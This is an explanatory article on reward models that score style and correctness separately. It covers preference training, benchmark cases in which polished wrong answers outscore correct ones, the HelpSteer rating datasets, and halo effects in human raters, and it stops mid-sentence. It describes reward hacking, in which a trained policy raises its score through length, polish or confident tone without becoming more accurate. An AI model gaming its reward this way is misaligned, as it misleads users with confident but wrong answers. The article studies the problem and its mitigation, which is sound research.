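# Reward models that score style and factual correctness separately

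## Why a single score mixes style with substance

A reward model is a program that reads a question and an answer and gives the answer a numerical score. To train a chat assistant, developers have a language model, called the policy, write answers. The reward model scores these answers, and the training procedure makes high-scoring ones more likely. Most reward models give a single score for overall quality. Others give one score for each attribute, which is a named quality that people rate separately, such as correctness or verbosity.

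The case for separate scores depends on a distinction between style and substance. Style is how an answer presents its content, including its length, formatting, tone and complexity of language. Substance is what the answer asserts or does, and whether that is right. The two are not always easy to separate, since a long explanation may be long because it covers more. But the difference is clear when an answer gives a wrong date in a tidy bulleted list or a correct date in a clumsy sentence.

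### From pairs of answers to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) made the standard recipe widely known. It describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, from GPT-3, a language model that could continue a text but often failed to do what a user asked. Hired labellers first wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Labellers then ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt. Each ranking breaks down into pairs with a winner and a loser (four answers give six pairs, nine give 36). The researchers used these pairs to train the reward model, a language model altered to output one number instead of predicting the next word.

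The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other. For a prompt *x* and answers *A* and *B* with scores *r*, it reads

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Equal scores give 50 per cent. A lead of one point gives about 73 per cent, and a lead of two points about 88. Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the loss

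$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where *y_w* is the winning answer, *y_l* the losing one, and the average runs over all the pairs. If the model puts the winner two points ahead, the loss on that pair is 0.13. If it puts the winner two points behind, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes the two scores towards the opposite order.

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change the predicted preferences. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a deep learning textbook, describes a reward model as a proxy learned from comparisons rather than an absolute measuring device. InstructGPT used this objective, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists Bradley–Terry as the most common basis for training a reward model.

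### From the score to the policy

With the reward model in hand, developers turn to the policy. It writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy's probabilities towards answers that score well. Left alone, this process tends to find answers that score highly and are not good. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Leaving aside an optional extra term that they used to preserve GPT-3's older skills, the training maximises

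$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} \,\right]$$

Here π is the policy, π₀ is the model it started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The log ratio is zero when both models give an answer the same probability, and it grows as the policy's probability for that answer rises.

The penalty guards against reward hacking, in which the policy raises its reward without improving what the reward should measure. It limits how far the policy moves but not in which direction, so it penalizes a drift towards longer answers as much as an equally large drift towards more accurate ones.

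Scores can also come from LLM judges and verifiers. An LLM judge is a language model that developers prompt to rate or compare answers. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, used GPT-4 as a judge and ran every comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers, because such judges can favour a position. A verifier checks correctness in a way that does not depend on whether anyone likes the answer, such as by running a unit test on code or comparing an answer with the known solution of a mathematics problem. Style can sway an LLM judge, as it can a person, but it cannot sway a unit test, although the test covers only what its author thought to test.

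### A wrong answer that scores higher

The benchmark *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reward models can tell correct answers from wrong ones when style varies. One example gives a reward model three short answers about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat in a sealed box is both alive and dead until someone looks. The correct term for this is quantum superposition, a combination of several states at once, not quantum entanglement, which is a link between the states of two particles.

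| Answer | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Names superposition | Yes | 4.48 |
| Same sentence, but names entanglement | No | 4.47 |
| Names entanglement and adds a closing clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics | No | 4.66 |

Replacing the right concept with the wrong one lowers the score by 0.01, while the closing clause, which adds nothing about the cat, raises it by 0.19. The longer wrong answer therefore scores 0.18 higher than the correct one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this gap means the wrong answer would be preferred about 54 per cent of the time. Liu and colleagues do not report that percentage. It is calculated from their published scores and assumes that these behave like Bradley–Terry scores, although the model learned from numerical ratings rather than pairs.

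Training can greatly magnify even a 54 per cent preference for the wrong answer. If a policy reached the exact optimum of the objective above, the initial odds between two answers would be multiplied by *e* raised to the score gap divided by β. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), an account of preference training in an open set-up, gives a β of 0.05. At that value, a gap of 0.18 multiplies the odds in favour of the wrong answer by about 37. This is also only an illustration, since the score and the penalty come from different projects with different scales, and real training runs stop well short of the optimum. Still, it shows why small, systematic biases in a reward model deserve attention.

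*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives a second example, in which two answers explain why leaves change colour in autumn. One is long, with bold type and several paragraphs, and invents an "autumn hormone". The other is brief and correct. FsfairX, a widely used open reward model, scored the false answer higher, at −3.0312 against −3.0468 for the correct one. The gap is tiny, and two hand-picked examples cannot show how often this happens, but they do show that style can outweigh a plain factual error.

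### What a preference label leaves out

A label in a preference dataset records which answer won but not why. If the winner was both correct and well laid out, the label doesn't show whether the rater chose it for its accuracy, its layout, or both. Raters may choose a longer answer because it looks more helpful, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out, or prefer a wrong answer because it sounds confident.

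Many labels together can separate style from substance, though one label cannot, if the data contain enough pairs that set a correct but plain answer against a wrong but polished one. Ordinary data collection doesn't guarantee this. A pair drawn at random may differ mainly in fluency or formatting, a problem that *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (2026) tries to solve by checking how much of the quality gap in each pair comes from the criterion of interest. And if the losing answers are all obviously bad, a reward model can rank the pairs correctly from coarse cues without learning anything subtle about truth.

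Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, frame this problem in terms of causal inference. No method can tell from the data which of two qualities people care about if the two always occur together, and it needs far more data to do so if they usually do. To measure the effect, they used UltraFeedback, a public dataset that rates each answer separately on several qualities. They generated artificial preference labels from a known rule (one quarter truthfulness, three quarters instruction-following), hid the two ratings from the reward model, and varied how strongly the qualities correlated in training. With a training correlation of 0.6, the model correctly predicted 67.8 per cent of new choices from similar data, but only 59.7 per cent from data where the correlation was negative. The correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63.

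Correlation between the qualities explains only part of that fall, because a model trained on uncorrelated qualities also dropped, from 69.3 to 64.5 per cent. Both qualities in the experiment also concern substance rather than style. The experiment is therefore evidence about correlated qualities in general, and applying it to style and correctness is a further inference, though a natural one.

Raters' limited time creates a less obvious obstacle. In the model in Xing (2026), *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, the real difference in quality between two answers is scaled down by how much attention the rater gives them, and the rater's default tastes are then added. Suppose a correct answer is better than a wrong one by 2 points, but checking is laborious, so only a tenth of that difference, 0.2, affects the vote. If the wrong answer is in a familiar format and the rater's taste for that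 format is worth 0.5, the correct answer has a net score of −0.3 and wins 43 per cent of the votes. A rater who checks everything and has no taste in formats would also choose an answer that really is worse by 0.3 points 43 per cent of the time. Xing proves that no reward model can distinguish such cases from votes alone, whatever its size and however many votes it learns from, so some information has to come from outside the vote.

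A single score can fit preference data well and still mix style with substance. If people consistently prefer familiar formats, a Bradley–Terry score fits that preference perfectly by making it part of the score. Xing also tested real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two language models, and found that no single score per model reproduces them exactly, though the best one loses only 0.0034 bits of information per comparison. The main problem with a single score is that it can predict people's choices well for the wrong reasons. An older paper, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), calls the result reward misidentification, where a learned reward does well on held-out preferences but produces poor behaviour once a system optimises it.

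### Why training takes the easier route

If a reward model combines correctness and polish in a single score, a policy can raise that score by improving either one. It can add a heading, a closing clause or a confident tone to an answer on any subject, but it can give the right answer only where it has the knowledge or can do the reasoning. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever the higher-scoring answers have in common, so it tends to favor polish, which the policy can add to its answer to any prompt.

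The reward model faces a similar imbalance one step earlier. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) uses mathematics as an example. Checking whether a solution is correct takes work, while its level of detail is easy to see, so a model may learn to use detail as a proxy for correctness. If most winning answers in the data are detailed or polite, the model may give those features more weight on all questions, including those where they are irrelevant.

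This argument rests on reasoning, and there is less direct evidence for it. In the closest experiment, Shinoda and colleagues used FsfairX to pick the best and worst of five answers to each of some 60,000 prompts. They then trained two language models on those picks with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on chosen and rejected answers without a reinforcement learning loop. The average answer became a fifth longer for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the increase was rather larger for Gemma-2-9B. But an LLM judge also preferred the new answers more often, even after a correction for length, so the extra text was not all padding. The experiment did not measure how much of the gain came from factual correctness.

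Training on a single score can still improve correctness. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward model, because InstructGPT had also learned from answers written by labellers. However, the labellers put helpfulness first when they ranked answers for training, and truthfulness and harmlessness first when they judged the finished model. Both priorities are defensible, but a single ranking can express only one of them at a time.

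### Scoring the attributes separately

The proposed remedy is to have raters score each attribute of an answer separately. The reward model then learns to predict each score with its own output, called an attribute head. Developers can choose how much weight each attribute gets, and can give verbosity a negative weight. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes a well-known reward model of this type, with heads for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. NVIDIA found that such models distinguish real helpfulness from length better than pairwise models do, but this is a developer's finding about its own product and needs outside testing.

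Separating style from correctness can fail in three places, starting with the ratings. Raters who don't check the facts before giving an overall score may not check them before scoring correctness either, and a good general impression of a response may raise all of its scores.

Separate scoring can also fail in the scoring model, even if the ratings are sound. In the cat example, URM-LLaMa-3-8B preferred the longer wrong answer even though it scores attributes separately. According to its model card, *URM LLaMa 3 8B*, it predicts the same five attributes as NVIDIA's model and adds them up with a weight of 0.74 on correctness and −0.33 on verbosity. The published total doesn't show whether the correctness head missed the error or whether other heads, such as complexity with its weight of 0.47, rose with the extra words and made up for the deduction.

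Finally, style and substance can mix in the trained policy. Reinforcement learning usually needs one number to maximise, so developers combine the separate scores before training starts, and a weighted sum lets a gain on one attribute offset a loss on another. With the weights on that model card, an answer that loses one point of correctness can make up the lost reward by gaining about 1.6 points of complexity.

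## How attribute ratings are collected

An attribute head can only learn from answers that someone has scored on each attribute. NVIDIA published two large collections of such answers, HelpSteer in 2023 and HelpSteer2 in 2024, and explained in detail how it made them. The language models that wrote the answers are now well out of date, but raters scored the same five attributes that NVIDIA's reward model and URM-LLaMa-3-8B predict.

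### HelpSteer

HelpSteer was built to address problems with an older dataset, Open Assistant, in which volunteers wrote and rated conversations. Models trained on Open Assistant did poorly at summarising, rewriting, classifying and other tasks that involve a reference text. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) suggest in *HelpSteer* that the long prompts these tasks need did not appeal to volunteers. HelpSteer's 10,459 prompts therefore include many of these tasks. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, wrote about half of the prompts, and the rest came from templates. An NVIDIA model with 43 billion parameters wrote four answers to each prompt.

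About 200 contractors in the United States rated the answers. Candidates had to show that their English was good enough, take a training course and pass a test in which they rated 35 sample answers. One rater scored each answer, without comparing it to the other three answers to the same prompt. At least two people reviewed each annotation, and NVIDIA ran its own checks afterwards. The finished dataset has 37,120 of a possible 41,836 rated answers.

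### What the five scores mean

Raters gave each attribute a score from 0 to 4. The guidelines define the attributes as follows.

| Attribute | Definition | A score of 0 | A score of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | "How useful and helpful the overall response is" | Misses the point of the request | Fully does what the user wanted |
| Correctness | "based on facts, no hallucinations, no mistakes"; also "covers everything required in the instruction" | Entirely wrong, or does not attempt the task | No errors and nothing necessary missing |
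| Coherence | "self-consistent in terms of content, style of writing", with no repetition | Incomprehensible | Clear and consistent throughout |
| Complexity | From language "that children can understand" to the language of experts | Basic | Expert |
| Verbosity | From "direct to the point" to "wordy" | Nothing beyond what the prompt asked for | Long, with extra detail |

A 4 is the best possible score for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. For complexity and verbosity, a 4 only means that the answer is very complex or wordy, which may or may not be what the user needs.

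The correctness score also measures completeness, and the HelpSteer2 guidelines call it "Correctness/Completeness". In a worked example for the HelpSteer raters, the prompt gives a paragraph about blue light and asks for a two-sentence summary. One answer copies only the paragraph's first sentence. It contains nothing false but gets 1 out of 4 for correctness because it doesn't do the task. A low correctness score can therefore mean that an answer contains errors, leaves something out, or both. Including completeness also ties the score to length to some extent, since a longer answer has more room to cover everything.

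The other attributes overlap too. Repetition lowers an answer's coherence and can also make it more verbose. Complexity measures both vocabulary and whether the answer would take an expert to write, which depends partly on its substance.

Rating guidelines are meant to keep style and substance apart. Under the HelpSteer2 guidelines, an incorrect answer can still be succinct. One example answer, which blames eczema on a tainted body and soul, gets 0 for correctness but 3 for coherence. In another example, a prompt asks for a "Yes or No" answer on whether a paragraph contains religious comments. The answer "No" and a full sentence with the same meaning both get 4 for correctness, but the full sentence loses a point for helpfulness.

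### What changed in HelpSteer2

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) took more than 95 per cent of the prompts for the second dataset, *HelpSteer2*, from ShareGPT, a site where people share their ChatGPT conversations. They sorted the prompts into about 1,000 topics and sampled evenly across them, with extra weight on the most complex ones. About 29 per cent of the samples are conversations with several turns.

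They also filtered out prompts that contained snippets of popular programming languages, because the raters had no coding expertise, and told raters to skip any remaining tasks that required it. The guidelines have no similar exclusion for medicine, law or physics, where a layperson may be just as unable to spot a mistake. Raters could mark how confident they were in each correctness score, and the lowest option was meant for cases where they could not verify key information. Wang and colleagues do not report how often raters chose that option.

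The answers were more varied than before. NVIDIA models of several sizes and generations wrote 86 per cent of them, Mixtral-8x7B (an open model from the French company Mistral) wrote 8 per cent, and people wrote 6 per cent. For some answers, the researchers told the model to aim for randomly chosen attribute scores, so that style would vary more. To make rating easier, they also cut the number of answers per prompt from four to two.

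Scale AI used about 1,000 raters, all in the United States, and at least three scored each answer. Each rater scored the two answers to a prompt one after the other, which helps keep the scores consistent. If the helpfulness scores for an answer differed by more than two points, two more people rated it, and the researchers kept the three ratings that agreed most. Scale AI also removed the work of raters it did not trust or who often disagreed with others. Finally, the researchers dropped any prompt where the helpfulness scores for either answer still differed by more than two points, which removed about 10 per cent of the samples.

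Altogether, about half of all annotations did not make it into the dataset, which contains 21,362 answers to 10,681 prompts.

This procedure removes careless ratings, but it can also remove careful ones, because raters can agree and still be wrong. Suppose an answer contains a subtle error. Two raters miss it and give 4 for helpfulness, while a third notices it and gives 0. The gap triggers two more ratings. If the new raters also miss the error, the procedure keeps the three ratings that agree most, all 4s, and discards the 0, unless a reviewer catches the error.

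### How far the raters agreed

Wang and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which compares the disagreement between two raters with the disagreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

Here *O* is the share of answers to which one rater gave score *i* and the other gave score *j*, and *E* is the share expected if their scores were unrelated. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0. Because the formula squares the differences, a gap of four points counts 16 times as much as a gap of one.

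| Attribute | Initial ratings | After improvements to the process | After final filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 |
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 |

Raters agreed more about correctness than about verbosity, even though correctness takes more work to check. One likely reason is that the style scales have no outside standard. Whether an answer is wordy depends on what the user expected, and raters may expect different things. The instructions were also unclear in places. For example, NVIDIA had to work out with Scale AI whether coherence ratings should take earlier turns of a conversation into account.

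A less obvious reason is that kappa depends on how much scores vary from answer to answer. If nearly all answers get similar scores, chance alone produces little disagreement, so even small differences between raters lower kappa a lot. Coherence scores in HelpSteer2 average 3.64 out of 4 with a standard deviation of 0.65, while the standard deviation for correctness is 1.27. The standard deviations and kappas suggest that two raters typically differed by about 0.8 points on correctness and 0.7 on each of coherence, complexity and verbosity. (This assumes that raters used the scales alike and that the published standard deviations describe individual ratings. If they describe averages of three ratings, all four gaps are about 0.9.) Wang and colleagues don't make this calculation, but it suggests that raters differed by about as many points on style as on correctness. Style scores varied less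 from answer to answer, so a similar amount of disagreement lowered kappa more.

Filtering probably also widened the gap in rater agreement between correctness and style. The last step removed samples on which raters disagreed about helpfulness. Helpfulness and correctness scores are closely correlated, so this also removed much of the disagreement about correctness. No step removed samples because of disagreement about style. The last step raised kappa by 0.078 for correctness, but by only 0.012 for verbosity and 0.011 for complexity. Filtering can't be the whole explanation, since correctness already had higher agreement in the initial ratings. Its lead over verbosity grew from 0.13 to 0.245, and the last step accounted for 0.066 of that increase.

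### How the attributes relate to helpfulness

Both papers report the Pearson correlation between each attribute and helpfulness, which is 0 if the two scores have no linear relationship and 1 if they rise together along a straight line.

| Attribute | Correlation in HelpSteer | Correlation in HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.853 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.635 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.236 | 0.181 |
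| Verbosity | 0.256 | 0.060 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the change to the stronger models that wrote the HelpSteer2 answers. Nearly all of these answers were coherent, so coherence no longer did much to separate good answers from bad ones, and factual accuracy mattered more. They also conclude that complexity and verbosity influenced the raters less than before. They consider this an advantage because a reward model trained on the data can learn that longer and more complex answers are not much more helpful.

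The explanation is plausible, but the spread of the scores also changed, which affects correlations by itself. Correctness scores varied more in HelpSteer2 than in HelpSteer. If the underlying relationship had stayed the same, then by the standard formula for a change in range, the wider spread alone would have raised the correlation from 0.853 to about 0.90, which is roughly half of the increase. Verbosity scores varied less, but by the same formula this would only have lowered their correlation from 0.256 to about 0.21. Most of the fall to 0.06 must have another cause, which could be better raters, different prompts or the deliberate variation in style. The two datasets differ in too many ways to tell which.

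In HelpSteer, coherence, complexity and verbosity hardly help to predict helpfulness once the correctness score is known. According to a regression in the first paper by Wang and colleagues, all four attributes together explain 73.0 per cent of the variation in helpfulness. Correctness alone explains 72.7 per cent, based on its correlation of 0.853 with helpfulness. In HelpSteer2, correctness alone explains 89 per cent, which could be because correctness makes answers more helpful or because of a halo effect in the ratings.

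The low correlation between verbosity and helpfulness is useful for training. The high correlation between correctness and helpfulness is a drawback, because the data contain few answers that raters found correct but unhelpful, or helpful but incorrect. Wang and colleagues list the uneven coverage of attribute combinations as a limitation of HelpSteer2.

### Open Assistant and UltraFeedback

Other datasets use different attributes or raters. Open Assistant's volunteers rated answers for quality, creativity and humour, among other things. Wang and colleagues found that creativity had a correlation of 0.34 with quality, and humour one of −0.10. Neither explains much of an answer's quality, and humour can make some answers worse, such as a business email. The larger problem for separating style from substance is that none of the three labels measures correctness. Quality is an overall judgement,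 so an answer with a low quality score may be false, badly written or both.

UltraFeedback, the dataset Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used in their experiment on correlated qualities, has separate scores for truthfulness and instruction-following, which HelpSteer combines under correctness. Its ratings come from GPT-4 rather than from people, which is cheaper and avoids rater fatigue, but GPT-4 may have biases of its own. Wang and colleagues objected that nobody had properly mapped GPT-4's biases as a rater, and they found it hard to trust such ratings unless people checked them afterwards. They also noted that OpenAI's terms forbid using its models' output to develop competing models.

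*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a paper from NVIDIA, repeats the criticism and argues that a dataset rated by GPT-4 can only be as good as GPT-4's judgement. On RewardBench, which tests whether a model can pick the better of two answers, GPT-4 was right 86.0 per cent of the time, well behind the best reward models trained on human ratings. GPT-4 also tends to prefer its own answers and those of models trained to resemble it. These points concern a model from 2023, and NVIDIA made them while promoting its own human-rated datasets. The RewardBench score also measures overall choices, so it doesn't show how well GPT-4 separates truthfulness from other qualities.

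Asking about each attribute separately does not guarantee independent scores. UltraFeedback's ratings for truthfulness and instruction-following are correlated, even though a language model assigned both.

### Specialist raters and overall preferences

HelpSteer3-Preference, which NVIDIA released in March 2025, addresses the lack of expertise among the earlier raters. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions contributed to its 40,476 comparisons of paired answers. Raters of science and mathematics answers needed a relevant degree, raters of code needed work experience in software engineering, and raters of answers in other languages had to be fluent in them. Coding prompts, which HelpSteer2 left out, make up 22 per cent of the dataset. Raters could use a search engine to check facts but could not use language models.

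The main label is now an overall preference, on a scale from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other, with a short written reason. Weighted kappa for these preferences is 0.890, higher than for any attribute in HelpSteer2. But Wang and colleagues again kept only the three ratings that agreed most and removed comparisons where even these were far apart, so the figure measures agreement in the filtered data, not how often two specialists would agree on a new pair of answers.

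Raters still had to score the same five attributes before they gave a preference, but the definitions had changed. Irrelevant information and failure to point out a false premise in the question counted against correctness in HelpSteer2, but they count against coherence in the new guidelines. Complexity now depends on how much expertise a reader needs to understand the answer, rather than on who could have written it. Correctness scores from the two datasets therefore do not measure quite the same thing, which matters to anyone who trains a model on both.

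The guidelines also include checkboxes for specific faults. "Contains incorrect information" and "Key information is missing" are separate boxes, so they distinguish errors from omissions, which the correctness score cannot do. NVIDIA collected the checkbox data but did not release it publicly.

### From scores to yes-or-no principles

*RLBFF*, a later NVIDIA project (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), replaces the five-point scales with yes-or-no judgements on named principles, such as whether the information is accurate or the code is readable. Wang, Zeng and colleagues argue that people use five-point scales differently, so one rater may give a 3 where another would give a 4. The problem is worse with narrow attributes, because it is hard to say where "concise" ends and "very concise" begins.

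Instead of asking raters for these judgements, they extracted them from comments that people had already written. A related dataset, HelpSteer3-Feedback, has up to three written comments on each answer, in which raters explain how helpful they found it. The researchers used a language model, DeepSeek V3, to list the principles that each comment mentions, decide whether the answer satisfies them, and quote the words in the comment that support this. They then filtered the results in several steps:

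- They rejected a principle if the quoted words did not plausibly come from the comment, which removed 2.2 per cent.
- They removed "helpfulness", because it is an overall judgement rather than a specific principle.
- They removed principles that an answer only partly satisfied (13.8 per cent), because words like "slightly" mean different things to different people.
- They kept a principle only if every other rater of the same answer had mentioned something similar. A second model measured the similarity, so that "accuracy" and "correctness" could count as a match.

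The last step was by far the strictest. About 100,000 of the 1.2 million principles remained, or some 33,000 after merging those that different raters had worded differently. They cover 1,414 distinct principles, with clarity, accuracy and relevance among the most common. Three volunteers each compared 126 extracted principles with the original comments, and the majority agreed with the extraction 88.9 per cent of the time. They did not check whether the comments were right about the answers.

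Language models are again involved in rating here, but they interpret human judgements instead of replacing them. Other projects go further and have language models do the rating. RewardAnything, which Wang and colleagues compare with their own reward model, learned from scores that four language models gave to answers on 200 criteria for content, structure, logic, tone and style.

Named principles make it much clearer what a rater was judging. For example, "accuracy of information" does not include completeness, which HelpSteer counts as part of "correctness". But the method only records what raters chose to write about, so if nobody mentions accuracy, the answer may be accurate or nobody may have checked. The strict filter also leaves an average of only 1.27 principles per surviving comment, so most comments yield a judgement on accuracy or clarity but not both, whereas HelpSteer raters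 had to score every attribute of every answer.

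## Whether raters can judge the attributes independently

Correctness and helpfulness ratings have a correlation of 0.943 in HelpSteer2, but raters may still have judged the two separately, depending on what produces the correlation.

### Why two scores rise and fall together

Two attributes can correlate because their definitions overlap. HelpSteer counts completeness as part of correctness, so an answer that covers only half of the request loses points for both correctness and helpfulness, even if raters follow the guidelines perfectly.

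The attributes themselves can also be correlated. A wrong dosage makes a medical answer less useful, however carefully people rate it. More capable language models tend to write answers that are more accurate and better organised, so correctness and coherence will correlate in datasets that mix strong and weak models.

The remaining cause is the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression influences the ratings of separate attributes. *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (Ito and Kashima, 2024) describes two ways this can happen. One very good or very bad attribute can raise or lower the scores of the others, or a general impression of the text can push every score in the same direction. Psychologists have studied the effect since at least 1920.

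If ratings of correctness and helpfulness are correlated because accurate answers really are more helpful, a reward model that learns the correlation has learned something true. But if the correlation comes from a halo effect, where raters' overall impression of an answer influences their correctness scores, the model's correctness head has partly learned to predict how good an answer seems.

### Discriminant validity

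Measures of different things have discriminant validity when they do not merely repeat one another. Height and weight measurements have it, even though tall people tend to be heavier. Some correlation between attributes is therefore acceptable, but it is hard to decide how much is too much.

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, use two statistics for this. The heterotrait-monotrait ratio, or HTMT, compares correlations between attributes with correlations within them:

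$$\text{HTMT}_{ij} = \frac{\overline{|r|}_{ij}}{\sqrt{\overline{|r|}_{ii}\;\overline{|r|}_{jj}}}$$

The numerator is the average correlation, ignoring signs, between measurements of attribute *i* and measurements of attribute *j*. The denominator combines the average correlations among repeated measurements of the same attribute. Suppose correctness measurements correlate with one another at 0.60, style measurements do too, and correctness measurements correlate with style measurements at 0.54. The ratio is 0.54 divided by 0.60, or 0.90. Feuer and colleagues set the limit at 0.85, so these two attributes would be too alike to count as separate.

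The other statistic, the cross-loading ratio, comes from factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden variables that could account for all the scores. Each attribute should depend mainly on its own hidden variable. The ratio compares the strength of that link with the attribute's strongest link to any other hidden variable. A ratio of 1 means no separation, and Feuer and colleagues treat 2 as strong separation.

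Neither statistic can distinguish a halo effect from a real connection or an overlap in definitions, since all three raise correlations. An experiment can do better by changing one attribute while keeping another the same. If the scores for the unchanged attribute still change, raters are not judging it independently.

### What raters notice in an answer

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, ran experiments of this kind, after first studying which errors affect overall ratings. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models wrote most of them, and the rest were human-written reference texts. One group of crowdworkers checked each text for ten types of error:

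- harmful content
- poor grammar or spelling
- acting outside a chatbot's scope, such as offering to make a phone call
- repetition
- refusal of a reasonable request
- wrong format or length
- irrelevant material
- factual errors
- inconsistency with information in the request
- self-contradiction

A different group rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Hosking and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Six of the ten types had an effect, and the other four were very rare. Refusals lowered the score most. Factual errors and inconsistency with the request lowered it much less, so Hosking and colleagues concluded that overall ratings under-represent both.

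People may care about facts more than this result suggests. The regression relied on crowdworkers to identify factual errors, and they agreed less about these than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement). If they missed many real errors, the regression will underestimate how much those errors matter. Factual errors are also harder to notice than refusals, and they affect a rating only if the rater notices them.

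### Answers to the wrong question

To check that the crowdworkers were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them an answer that the same model had written to a different prompt. The workers rated the mismatched answer lower than the other answer in the pair more than 97 per cent of the time.

These mismatched answers also provide a good test for a halo effect. A recipe for sloe gin is just as accurate under a question about changing a tyre, so raters should mark it down for relevance but not for factual accuracy. The crowdworkers correctly marked the mismatched answers as irrelevant and inconsistent with the request, and correctly treated them like other answers for repetition, refusal and formatting. But they marked them as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often than other answers.

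A real connection between relevance and factuality can't explain this result, because pairing an answer with the wrong prompt does not change its facts. Overlapping definitions are also an unlikely explanation. The instructions told workers to judge facts regardless of the request and to check them on Wikipedia or Google, and explained that a correct but irrelevant answer should pass on factuality. A hurried worker could still have taken "factually incorrect" to mean "the wrong answer". Hosking and colleagues suspect instead that workers formed an early impression of each answer, which influenced their later judgements. However, answering the wrong question is an obvious fault, and a clumsy sentence or an ugly layout may influence other judgements much less.

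Asking raters for several scores at once also makes those scores correlate more strongly. Hosking and colleagues had the error checkers rate overall quality too, and their overall scores correlated more strongly with almost every type of error than those from the group that rated only overall quality. HelpSteer's raters also scored helpfulness together with the other attributes, which may have raised the correlations.

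### Confident answers

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues collected 1,500 answers from five language models. They varied the tone by giving the models hidden instructions to write cautiously, assertively, in simple language or in complex language, or no such instruction. Separate groups of crowdworkers marked errors, rated overall quality, and rated how assertive and complex each answer was.

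The instructions could also change how many errors the answers actually contained, so the researchers themselves annotated a subset of 300 examples for each type of error. The table shows the percentage of answers with a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Instruction | Marked by crowdworkers | Found by the researchers | Crowdworkers' rate as a share of the researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 | 57% |
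| None | 4.3 | 20.3 | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 | 9% |
| Simple language | 5.1 | 25.0 | 20% |
| Complex language | 4.4 | 18.6 | 24% |

The researchers found more factual errors in the assertive answers than in the cautious or unmodified ones, but crowdworkers marked the fewest errors in the assertive answers and the most in the cautious ones. The cautious answers contained fewer errors, probably because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

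If the researchers divided the 300 examples evenly, each of their percentages is based on about 60 answers and could easily be off by ten percentage points. The gap between the crowdworkers and the researchers is 22.3 points for assertive answers and 5.4 points for cautious ones. By a rough calculation from these sample sizes, the difference between the two gaps is a little over twice its standard error, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation. The researchers also knew what they were testing and acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased.

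Complex language had no clear effect on how many factual errors crowdworkers marked, but tone did affect their judgement of repetition. They found repetition in 1.2 per cent of assertive answers, while the researchers found it in 10.5 per cent.

Assertive answers also received higher overall ratings, with a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and quality. This could mean that raters reward confidence, or that better answers sound more confident. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, was more assertive than other models at the same level of rated quality. This suggests that such training can increase assertiveness more than quality, but they call the evidence preliminary because the models differed in other ways too. Cohere's Command 52B got similar quality ratings with a less assertive tone, so the two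 qualities can vary separately.

The language models in this study are out of date, but better models do not make human raters better at checking facts. If newer models make subtler errors, crowdworkers may miss even more of them.

### A reliability check on HelpSteer2

The published figures for HelpSteer2 allow a different check. Even if correctness and helpfulness were the same quality, independent random errors in the two scores would keep their correlation below 1. The reliability of the scores therefore sets a ceiling on the correlation, and comparing the observed correlation with this ceiling tests whether the errors are independent.

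The calculation below does not appear in the HelpSteer2 paper. It applies two standard formulas to the paper's figures. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of *n* raters from the reliability of one. If weighted kappa stands for the reliability of one rater, the average of three has a reliability of

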